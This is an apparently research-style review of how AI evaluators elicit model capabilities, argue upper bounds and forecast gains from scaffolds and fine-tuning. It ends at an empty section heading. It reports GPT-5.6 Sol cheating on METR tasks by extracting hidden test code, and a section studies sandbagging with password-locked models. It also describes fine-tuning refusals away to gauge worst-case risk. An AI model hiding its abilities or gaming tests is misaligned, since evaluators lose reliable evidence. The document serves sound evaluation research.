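METR compared scaffolds that all provided the basic functions the model needed. Even ReAct, the simplest, lets a model act, see the result and build on it. Claude Code and Codex added longer prompts and to-do lists, and Claude Code also added helper agents. On METR's tasks, these additions refined a setup that already worked.

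The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness took away the earlier reasoning that OpenAI's models rely on. OpenAI trains the models with that reasoning still available and runs them that way in its products. Losing it is especially harmful in these games, because a player's main task is to learn the rules over many moves. A model that has to work out the rules again will probably waste actions, and so lose points even on levels it completes.

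Under METR's guidelines, this would probably count as a spurious failure, since one small change removes it on almost any long task. ARC Prize left it in place deliberately because it wants to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The score of 62.7% is a reasonable measure of Astra's performance under those conditions, but a poor estimate of the most it could do.

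### Worst-case fine-tuning of an open model

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. Anyone with the weights can train away its refusals of harmful requests, so OpenAI's usual tests, run on a model that still refuses, would not have answered this. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

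They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. They used the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. For comparison, they tested o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

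The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used web browsing better. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. That rise greatly exaggerates how much the model learned, because the zero did not measure its ability. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average.

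Cybersecurity scores hardly changed. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on the hardest set of puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of the longer exercises on simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused these tasks, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for agent work, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more specialised training added little.

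They also tried other methods of raising the cybersecurity scores and reported that none added more than four points. That figure does not cover very large numbers of attempts. They estimated, by extrapolating a curve, that the model would solve 75% of the hardest puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. This suggests that repeated attempts could raise the score much further for someone able to make them.

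OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level. The experiment contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have fallen short of the model's maximum capability, because their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't fine-tune the competing open models, which makes their own model look more capable by comparison and so strengthens their conclusion that the release added little to what was already available.

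### Prize competitions and a $36 budget

Before 2025, several teams reported low scores for cybersecurity agents, which other teams soon raised. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two cases. In one, Meta had reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of software flaw, and a team at Google's Project Zero raised them to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. In the other, scores on a set of beginners' puzzles called InterCode-CTF rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. The 40% comes from a 2023 paper and the 92% from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so a better model probably explains part of that rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal more cyber capability than pre-release tests had measured.

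Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, proposed paying outsiders to look for gains from better elicitation. In March 2025 they opened two security competitions to AI agents, with $7,500 in prizes. The first had 20 puzzles that agents could work on locally. Seven agents entered, including two from Palisade, and four solved all but one of the puzzles. The second was an annual contest with 62 puzzles and over 8,000 human teams. Three agent names appeared in both competitions.

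| Agent | First event (20 puzzles) | Second event (62 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, from a security start-up | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's version of Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 2 |

Petrov and Volkov chose puzzles for the first event so that React&Plan, their existing agent, would solve about half. It solved 14 and the best entries solved 19, which they took as evidence of the power of crowdsourcing. However, one of the four entries that solved 19 was their own, and it was just Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of puzzle. Palisade could have found the higher score without the competition, although it might not have known to look for it.

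The second event gives crowdsourcing more support. About two-thirds of its puzzles required an agent to communicate with another machine, which Palisade's scaffold wasn't designed to do. Palisade's best agent solved 5 of the 62 puzzles, and CAI solved four times as many. If Palisade had been the only entrant, its score would have looked like a limitation of the model. However, the entries may have used different models, and each agent's score comes from a single event, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffolds.

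The amount of work behind an entry did not predict its score well in the first event. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold and solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. Another participant solved the same number after spending 17 hours adapting existing scaffolds. Neither could have scored much higher, so comparing their scores is a weak test of whether the extra hours helped. Counting the developers' time, the prize money was only a small part of the real cost. The organisers invited nine start-ups that build security agents, and none accepted.

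Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked what an attacker could gain with very little money and no outside help. They set a budget of eight hours on one high-end AI chip, at a total cost of less than $36. They tried five kinds of enhancement, from repeated attempts to further training, on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Their main test was 36 of the InterCode-CTF puzzles.

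The original agent solved 58% of the 36 puzzles with a single attempt at each, and the best enhancement within the budget raised this by more than 40%. If that increase is relative, as the paper describes it, the success rate rose to at least 81%. With so few puzzles, each success rate has a standard error of 6 to 8 percentage points. The improved agent could also try a puzzle repeatedly and succeeded if any attempt did, so the gain reflects both a more effective agent and more attempts.

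Repeated attempts are realistic when an attacker can restart from the same point and tell whether an attempt worked, for example when searching a copy of a program for flaws. They are much less useful against a live system that locks an account after several failures. Wei and colleagues found larger gains where the agent could start again, and recommended assessing the two cases separately. They also advised evaluators to increase the number of attempts and the length of each run until scores stop rising, and to show that they have stopped.

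### The models and settings in academic papers

Most people learn what AI can do from studies in which researchers make little attempt to find the most a model can do. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. For each paper, it compared the strongest model tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

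In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points below the best available. Of the 12,668 papers the audit scored this way, 82% used a model weaker than the best. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the others, the audit usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 scored papers that stated a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, though these papers may not be typical.

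The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a weaker model although the same company had released a stronger one within 90 days of it, and the median difference for this group was 12.63 points. More than half of the group tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available, and these papers qualify only because of how the audit dates the two releases. Moving GPT-4's date by one day reduces the median to 8.54 points.

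Few papers described their settings well enough for a reader to judge the elicitation. Among full texts, 21% of those about models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on, and only 5.6% of those about models that could use tools stated whether the model had any. Other researchers may have used these features without mentioning it, so the figures measure poor reporting rather than poor elicitation. Even so, the audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested.

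The audit found no sign that papers reporting failures had used weaker models than papers reporting successes. It didn't repeat any of the studies with better models or settings, so it doesn't show how many of their conclusions would change.

To illustrate how poor settings could add up, the audit starts with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and lowers it to 9.9% by multiplying nine losses as if they were independent. Six of the losses are estimates based on loosely related comparisons, and the three measured directly also involve a change of model. The result is therefore weak evidence about the size of any real elicitation gap, especially since experiments that test enhancements together often find that their effects overlap.

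### What predicts a large gap

The largest gains came when the starting setup kept the model from using abilities it already had, or left out something it needed for most of the tasks. Before post-training, GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's reasoning, OpenAI's safety training made its open model refuse biology questions, and Palisade's scaffold could not communicate properly with other machines. The gains were small when a competent developer had already trained the model for agent work and the starting scaffold covered the basics, as in METR's additions to GPT-4 and OpenAI's cybersecurity fine-tuning.

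This pattern is easier to see afterwards, because someone usually discovers that a component was missing by adding it. Evaluators can still check for the most common omissions before trusting a low score. They can compare their setup with how the developer runs the model in its own products, count refusals, and confirm that the agent can take every action the tasks require. If the real user could make many attempts and recognise a success, a score from one attempt is probably also far below what that user could achieve.

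The amount spent on elicitation is much less informative, because spending helps only if it addresses something that is limiting the model. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, while fine-tuning meant to match what an attacker with a seven-figure budget could do barely changed gpt-oss's cybersecurity results.

These studies don't show how common large gaps are, because researchers are more likely to publish a surprising improvement than an unsuccessful search for one. A small gap on one test is poor evidence that the gap will be small on another. Palisade's version of Claude Code tied for the highest score in the first competition, but a week later it solved only a quarter as many puzzles as the best agent.

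## Can the best elicited result serve as an upper bound?

When a team elicits a model as well as it can and the model still fails at a dangerous task, the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Developers who want an upper bound also have to argue that if a team at least as capable as any likely attacker has failed to get the model to do the task, an attacker will probably fail too. This argument has five premises.

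1. The testers are at least as skilled at getting results from the model as the users they stand in for.
2. They have at least as much access, including the ability to fine-tune the model if those users will have it.
3. They have at least as much money and time.
4. No better enhancement appears while people rely on the conclusion.
5. Failure on the test tasks implies failure on the real task.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two uses of this argument. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts one on how dangerously the model might behave in use, on inputs that the tests didn't include. The five premises concern the first use. A skilled team can satisfy all of them and still be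 wrong about the second if the model behaves differently in tests and in use.

### Comparing the testers with the users

Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The contractors can't match everyone who works on open models, but when those people publish a better scaffold, the contractors can use it too. This makes the premise about skill plausible for lone attackers. It is much less plausible for a well-funded group, which can hire equally good people and keep its methods secret.

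Testers often have better access than attackers because they may get a version of the model without its usual safeguards, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. They lose this advantage if an attacker obtains the weights.

Users usually have more time with a model than its evaluators do. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, tested it on five tasks, and called the evaluation preliminary. People may use a released model for months.

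Even a team as good as the attacker provides only a weak bound. Suppose both have the same unknown chance of completing a project, and that before the test every chance from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. If the testers make one full attempt and fail, the probability that k equally good attackers all fail is 2/(k + 2). That is two-thirds for one attacker but only one-sixth for ten. Evaluators usually know more beforehand, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they show why testers need a clear advantage over the attackers for their result to serve as an upper bound, especially when there may be many attackers.

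The premise about tasks is hard to check because the real task is often too dangerous or too long to use as a test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks can both overestimate and underestimate what AI systems can do. Overestimates happen when developers optimise for a precisely specified test, or when its questions leak into the training data. These errors are safe for an upper bound. The harmful error is an underestimate, which happens when a model fails a test for reasons that wouldn't apply in real use, such as a missing tool.

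Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing easier parts of the dangerous task. If the model can't complete a necessary step even when evaluators give it everything it needs, it probably can't complete the whole task alone. A person could still do that step for the model, so the bound also depends on how much help the user can provide.

### What a run of failures proves

If a configuration succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% when p is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because ln 0.05 is about −3. If all n attempts fail, evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that this configuration's success rate is below about 3/n.

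The last column of the table gives the chance that a user with 100 attempts succeeds at least once, assuming the highest success rate that remains plausible.

| Failed attempts, with no successes | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

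METR's usual six runs per task provide a very loose upper bound on any one task. If evaluators fail all 100 of their attempts at a task, a user who also makes 100 attempts could still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a chance above 10%, the evaluators need about 28 times as many failed attempts as the user can make. These figures apply only if the user can recognise a success and can keep trying after failures.

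The attempts must also be independent. Ten failures at each of ten tasks provide much less information about an eleventh task than 100 independent failures would, because some tasks are harder than others. If the model can reliably do some tasks and never does the rest, the effective sample size is ten, and the upper limit on the share of tasks it can do is 26%.

The rule applies only to configurations that the evaluators tested. OpenAI's released gpt-oss model scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. A thousand such refusals would correctly put that configuration's success rate below 0.3%, but the bound would no longer apply once someone trained the refusals away.

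Running more attempts in the same setup therefore can't replace trying different setups. Trying many setups doesn't give a similar formula either, because evaluators don't choose their prompts and scaffolds at random from everything an attacker might try. For example, if fifty scaffolds all lack the same tool, their failures provide little more evidence than one failure would.

### METR's attempts to bound reasoning models

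In 2024, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, early versions of OpenAI's first reasoning model, on tasks involving autonomous work and AI research. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR still reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

METR had worked with the models for only a short time, and small changes to the scaffold had already brought substantial gains. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and the models seemed good at reasoning and planning. All of this suggested that more work would have raised their scores. The models scored about the same as an existing model, but the evidence that they had reached their limit was much weaker than for that model.

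The main difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was cheating. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR used three methods to calculate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
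|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for scoring what the model achieved under the rules, but the score may be too low to serve as an upper bound, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success can make the score too high, because it credits the model with work it may have been unable to do.

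Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. More runs of the same kind wouldn't help if the model kept cheating on those tasks. METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a different setup might produce more attempts without cheating.

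A set of tasks can show an upper limit only if it contains tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, to only 31. Few tasks can therefore show where a model with a horizon of many hours starts to fail, and METR says that 270 hours is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

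METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks. This is reasonable evidence for a broad conclusion. However, the trend is least useful when a model improves much faster than expected, and a reliable upper bound would matter most in that case.

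### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

A model might deliberately perform worse on a test than it could. This can happen even when the testers are more skilled than likely users, so evaluators need some evidence that their methods would recover a hidden ability. Researchers can try the methods on password-locked models, which hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password.

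*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model when a password was missing, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Task | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Writing code and solving mathematics problems | Close to full; one demonstration was often enough for most of it |
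| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Explaining mistakes in code | Partial, with a large gap remaining |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | All four tasks | Often far from full, however many answers they used |
| Reinforcement learning | Writing code and explaining mistakes | Most of it, if the starting answers were good enough |

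Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct answers, so it needed a way to check answers but didn't need good demonstrations. It worked less well on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. When the locked model had learned to produce random text, reinforcement learning recovered none of its hidden ability.

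The result for weaker demonstrations matters for real evaluations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the earlier version was worse at those tasks, the fine-tuned model may have scored below its best. The same problem will arise when models become better than the people who write the demonstrations.

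When researchers had hidden a model's ability in several subjects, demonstrations in one of them often recovered its ability in the others, even when each subject had a different password. Demonstrations in a subject where nothing was hidden were not very effective. Evaluators therefore need examples of the kind of task on which the model is underperforming, and they may not know which kind that is.

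In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model with a hidden ability. Prompting was unreliable, and neither training on other tasks nor training the models to stop refusing requests worked.

The same training also improved some models that weren't hiding anything, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability. Evaluators who only want to know how well the model can do don't need to determine whether it had, as long as they test the trained model on fresh questions.

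The 100% recovery rate comes from the main exercise, which included only two models with hidden abilities. Two successes out of two are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%, by the same calculation as for a run of failures. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

The difficulty of restoring a hidden ability depends on how researchers hid it. In a small artificial task, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to restore the ability when models had learned to hide it from the start of training as when they had learned to hide it through later fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) added a second kind of model, made with circuit breaking instead of ordinary password training.

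*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses both kinds to test a different approach, which changes selected attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different places in the text. The paper reports that this can reveal hidden abilities with little effect on the accuracy of models that aren't hiding any. The approach still needs suitable examples, and the researchers set aside 400 multiple-choice questions for training and tuning.

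These experiments are good evidence that a little fine-tuning can recover an ability when evaluators have correct demonstrations of the task. They are weaker evidence about ordinary models, since researchers deliberately made every test model underperform. They also can't show whether fine-tuning recovers abilities that nobody knows how to bring out, because researchers must know the full level of performance to measure how much they recovered, as Redwood Research notes. The password reveals only what a prompt could have revealed, so full recovery doesn't set an upper bound on what tools or extensive further training could add.

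### A bound for a stated user and period

An upper bound doesn't have to cover every possible system. A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know that a particular group of people won't be able to do a particular task with it before the next evaluation, which is a much easier claim to support.

METR made a claim of this kind about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 for two dangers: automating AI research, and models copying themselves and operating outside human control. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even 350 minutes is less than a working day, so the true horizon could be several times the estimate and still be far shorter than a research project lasting months. The intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol were wider and left much less room for error.

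METR also relied on the model being similar to its predecessor. It had already found that incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create these two dangers, and it saw no changes in the new model's design, training incentives or means of acting that would undermine that finding. Such a change would be a reason to test again even if the time horizon had barely increased.

A developer might want to claim that a lone attacker with $10,000 can't use its model to break into a particular kind of network in the next six months. To gather useful evidence, a team could spend well over $10,000, switch off the safeguards and fine-tune the model on good demonstrations. The claim would be stronger if scores had stopped rising as the team added attempts and improved its scaffold, and if a second team working independently couldn't beat them. It would be stronger still if the model consistently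 failed easier parts of the attack, and if the same procedure had restored a hidden ability in a similar model. A safety margin can then allow for some remaining error, but it can't replace testing a setup the attacker is likely to use.

The six-month limit matters because techniques are less likely to stay fixed over longer periods. Redwood Research proposes treating each period as if conditions were constant and repeating the evaluation when scaffolds or training methods improve. This works while the model stays on secure servers, because the developer can restrict access if a new test finds a dangerous ability. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model, so the bound would have to cover any enhancements people develop while anyone still has a copy.

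## Can gains measured today forecast what later systems will do?

There are two kinds of forecasts about enhancements. The first estimates how much a known technique will add to a later model. A company that has built a scaffold needs this estimate before it decides whether to keep the scaffold next year. The second estimates how much new techniques will add to an existing model. This matters most when people outside the company have the model's weights, because they can keep applying new techniques to their copies for years.

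A known technique may add less to a later model because the developer has trained the same behaviour into it, or because the model already solves most of the tasks. It may also add more, because a stronger model can use a technique that was too difficult for earlier ones.

### Medprompt and the first reasoning model

Researchers at Microsoft combined several prompting techniques into a method called Medprompt. For each medical question, Medprompt finds similar questions with known answers and shows them to the model, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. It then asks the new question several times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and submits the most common answer. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 with Medprompt, and without medical fine-tuning, made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist systems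 on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions.

A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested the same techniques on o1-preview. With a plain prompt, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. It also did better on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended (98.2% to 92.7%), so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its lead.

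Some parts of Medprompt no longer helped with o1-preview. Showing the model five solved questions clearly lowered its MedQA score, and such examples lowered scores slightly on average across all the tests. Voting still raised the score on every test. A more detailed description of the task helped a little, and scores tended to rise when the prompt told the model to take its time.

A likely reason is that OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason before answering, which was much of what the solved examples had taught GPT-4 to do. Voting, by contrast, cancels out some of the errors that vary from run to run, and a model that reasons well still makes some of those. Treating Medprompt as one enhancement with one gain would have produced a poor forecast for o1-preview, while separate forecasts for each part of Medprompt could have allowed for this difference.

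The small gains on o1-preview are weak evidence about how much enhancements would help on harder questions. A model that scores 96% on MedQA can improve by at most 4 points, and the real limit may be lower because some of the questions contain errors, as Nori and colleagues note. But this limit can't explain why the solved examples lowered the score.

Old enhancements can also remain useful after a better model appears. On all 1,273 MedQA questions, GPT-4o scored about 88% with a few examples, at a total cost of about $5, and about 92% with Medprompt, for about $50. The newer o1-preview scored about 96% with five votes, for about $500. Of these three systems, someone with $50 to spend would have done best with GPT-4o and Medprompt.

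### One prompt, different effects

Later studies also found that gains from prompting don't transfer reliably from one model to another. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), chain-of-thought prompting works only on models above a certain size, but that size is falling as developers fine-tune models to reason this way. A failure on a small model from 2022 is therefore poor evidence that the method would fail on a model of the same size today.

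The most advanced reasoning model that Pushkin and colleagues tested did worse with solved examples than with none, even when a model had written the examples. They warn that researchers who still use human-written examples as the standard baseline will exaggerate the benefit of new methods. For example, Mathstral scored almost 10 points lower with human-written examples than with none. A new method that only matched Mathstral's score without examples would therefore appear to add almost 10 points. A forecaster who expected the next model to gain the same 10 points would mostly be predicting how much its score recovers when a bad prompt is removed.

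Newer models don't always gain less from enhancements. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, the reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 32.4 points at one difficulty level but lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a much older model, by 15.6 points at the same level. Llama-3.1-8B, older still, gained between 12 and 18 points at that level and the levels below it. The paper treats each change as specific to the combination of model and prompt. AISI's cybersecurity tests show a clearer trend, with newer models gaining more from large token budgets than older ones did.

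The trend in an enhancement's gain over the last few models is usually the best guide to its gain on the next one. Even this trend fails as a guide when developers change how they train models, as OpenAI did with o1-preview.

### Training methods whose benefit grows with scale

The most careful measurements of how gains change with scale concern training methods rather than enhancements. Ho and colleagues estimated that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by measuring the innovations separately. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and calculated how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance.

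Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together gave a factor of 7.9. Including other researchers' estimates of the gains from better data, better tokenization, and designs that use only part of the model for each token raises this to about 76. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Much of the missing gain may come from innovations that bring larger gains at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 levels of compute, the total gain rose to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the same innovations might have brought a gain of about 20.

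That total is very uncertain, and it falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. It also doesn't show how scaffolds behave. Gundlach and colleagues say that scaffolding's effects could depend on scale, but they didn't study this.

These results show how wrong a forecaster could be by assuming that a gain stays fixed. Suppose an enhancement has a CEG of 5 on today's model, and the next model uses ten times the training compute. If the enhancement behaves like the Transformer, whose advantage nearly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, its CEG will be almost 10. If it behaves like the choice of optimiser, which had about the same effect at every scale, its CEG will still be 5. If the developer has already trained the same behaviour into the new model, the CEG may be close to 1. The forecaster can't tell from the original measurement which of these to expect.

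Scale also matters when extending a trend into the future. If past efficiency gains came partly from using known methods at larger scales, later gains will slow when growth in compute slows, even if researchers keep inventing methods at the same rate.

### New enhancements for an existing model

In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues published a rough estimate of how quickly new enhancements improve a fixed model. They wrote it for SaferAI, which was estimating the risks from advanced models, including models whose weights become public or get stolen.

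They listed enhancements by date and estimated the CEG of each on an average task. They aimed to include only techniques that took no more than 10% of the original training compute and no more than 100 times the usual compute per answer, but some entries exceeded the second limit. They then discounted the gains for overlap, calculated the combined CEG available at each date, and fitted a line to the results.

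The line rises by a factor of about 10 a year, and a rough check using its two ends gives a similar rate. In May 2020, the only enhancement on the list was few-shot prompting, with a CEG of 26. By October 2023, the discounted total was about 45,000, or about 1,750 times as high. That is a factor of about 9 a year over almost three and a half years.

The rate depends heavily on the discount. Lifland and colleagues chose a constant of 0.6, where lower values mean more overlap. The table converts their results for other values they considered defensible.

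| Constant | Growth in combined CEG per year |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times |
| 0.45 | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 40 times |

They had no data for choosing between these values. They suspected that the rate was too high in one respect, because newer enhancements used more compute, and too low in another, because they had missed some techniques. They expected the two errors to roughly cancel, but this was also a guess.

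The gains from enhancing a single model can't grow indefinitely. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for any enhancements to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would limit the combined CEG on that task to less than 10,000. Their total for 2023 is already more than four times that limit. The total is for an average task and no particular model, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other, but the comparison is another reason to doubt the total.

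They concluded that forecasters needed experiments more than better formulas. They recommended keeping a model fixed, testing many combinations of enhancements on it, and forecasting its scores directly instead of converting them into compute. The factorial experiments published in 2026 do part of this, but they don't give a rate of progress because they don't compare the best enhancements from different years on the same old model.

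Such comparisons are rare because people lose interest in old models. Scher estimates that a developer keeps a base model for a little under a year and a flagship version of it for only a few months, so developers have little reason to keep improving either. He says that nobody can currently disprove, for example, the claim that a strong team could get today's best models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks, given four years and 10% of the original training compute. Most people he knows of in the field would probably call this false, but nobody has tried to find out.

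### Agent scores forecast for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a two-step method to forecast the best agents' scores directly, without using compute-equivalent gains.

1. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models by release date. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one.
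2. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the relationship between a model's rating and its score on a benchmark, then used the two together to predict future scores.

The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models in one simple scaffold, which gave them a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best public results, which came from scaffolds that varied from model to model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

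| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast for January 2026, high elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | None |

The best published scores on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 were close to 81%, the figure *Frontier Lag* uses as the starting point for its illustration. The high forecast was therefore too high by about 6 points, which is a good result for a forecast made almost a year earlier, especially since Pimpale and colleagues estimated that scores would reach 90% anywhere from October 2025 to September 2027.

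The low forecast was probably much too low, though it is harder to check because it applies to one simple scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives software repair scores between 73.2% and 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 in several scaffolds. Some of those scaffolds may have been better than the simple one, but even the lowest score is 19 points above the forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast because their method didn't account for reasoning training, which was just beginning to spread. They expected a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds, about the same as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2026, developers had trained their models extensively for agent work, so a simple scaffold probably missed much less of what the models could do. They forecast the performance of the best systems fairly accurately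 but overestimated how much elicitation would add.

Pimpale and colleagues think the gap on Cybench is narrow for a different reason, namely that few people had tried hard to raise scores on that benchmark. The high forecast for Cybench therefore assumes that effort will stay low, so it would be a poor estimate of what a determined team could achieve.

### What overlap and synergy do to a forecast

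Overlap also affects forecasts that convert gains into time. Suppose two enhancements each have a CEG of 5. If the gains multiply, the pair has a CEG of 25. With an overlap ratio of 0.6, the pair's CEG is 25^0.6, or about 6.9. A ratio of 1.3, which indicates synergy, gives 25^1.3, or about 66.

Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the training compute of the largest models was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a CEG of 25 is equivalent to two years of growth in compute, because 5² is 25. Overlap reduces this to 1.2 years and synergy increases it to 2.6, so the way the two enhancements combine can change the forecast by about 17 months. The difference grows with more enhancements. With four gains of 5, the same ratios give 2.4 and 5.2 years.

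The choice of growth rate matters even more. The largest models aren't always the best, and Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That is growth by a factor of about 1.55 a year at most. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of rough notes by Eli Lifland, instead estimates that compute for the best models grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and that better software contributes another factor of 6.3, for a combined factor of about 28 a year.

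| Overlap ratio | CEG of the pair | Years at 1.55 times a year | Years at 5 times a year | Years at 28 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 25 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 | 66 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

These figures don't mean that someone with the two enhancements is that many years ahead of everyone else. The first two growth rates cover only training compute, and models also improve for other reasons. The last column is the most relevant for comparing the enhanced model with what developers will soon release, but its growth rate may already include the gain from some enhancements.

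### Counting the same gain twice

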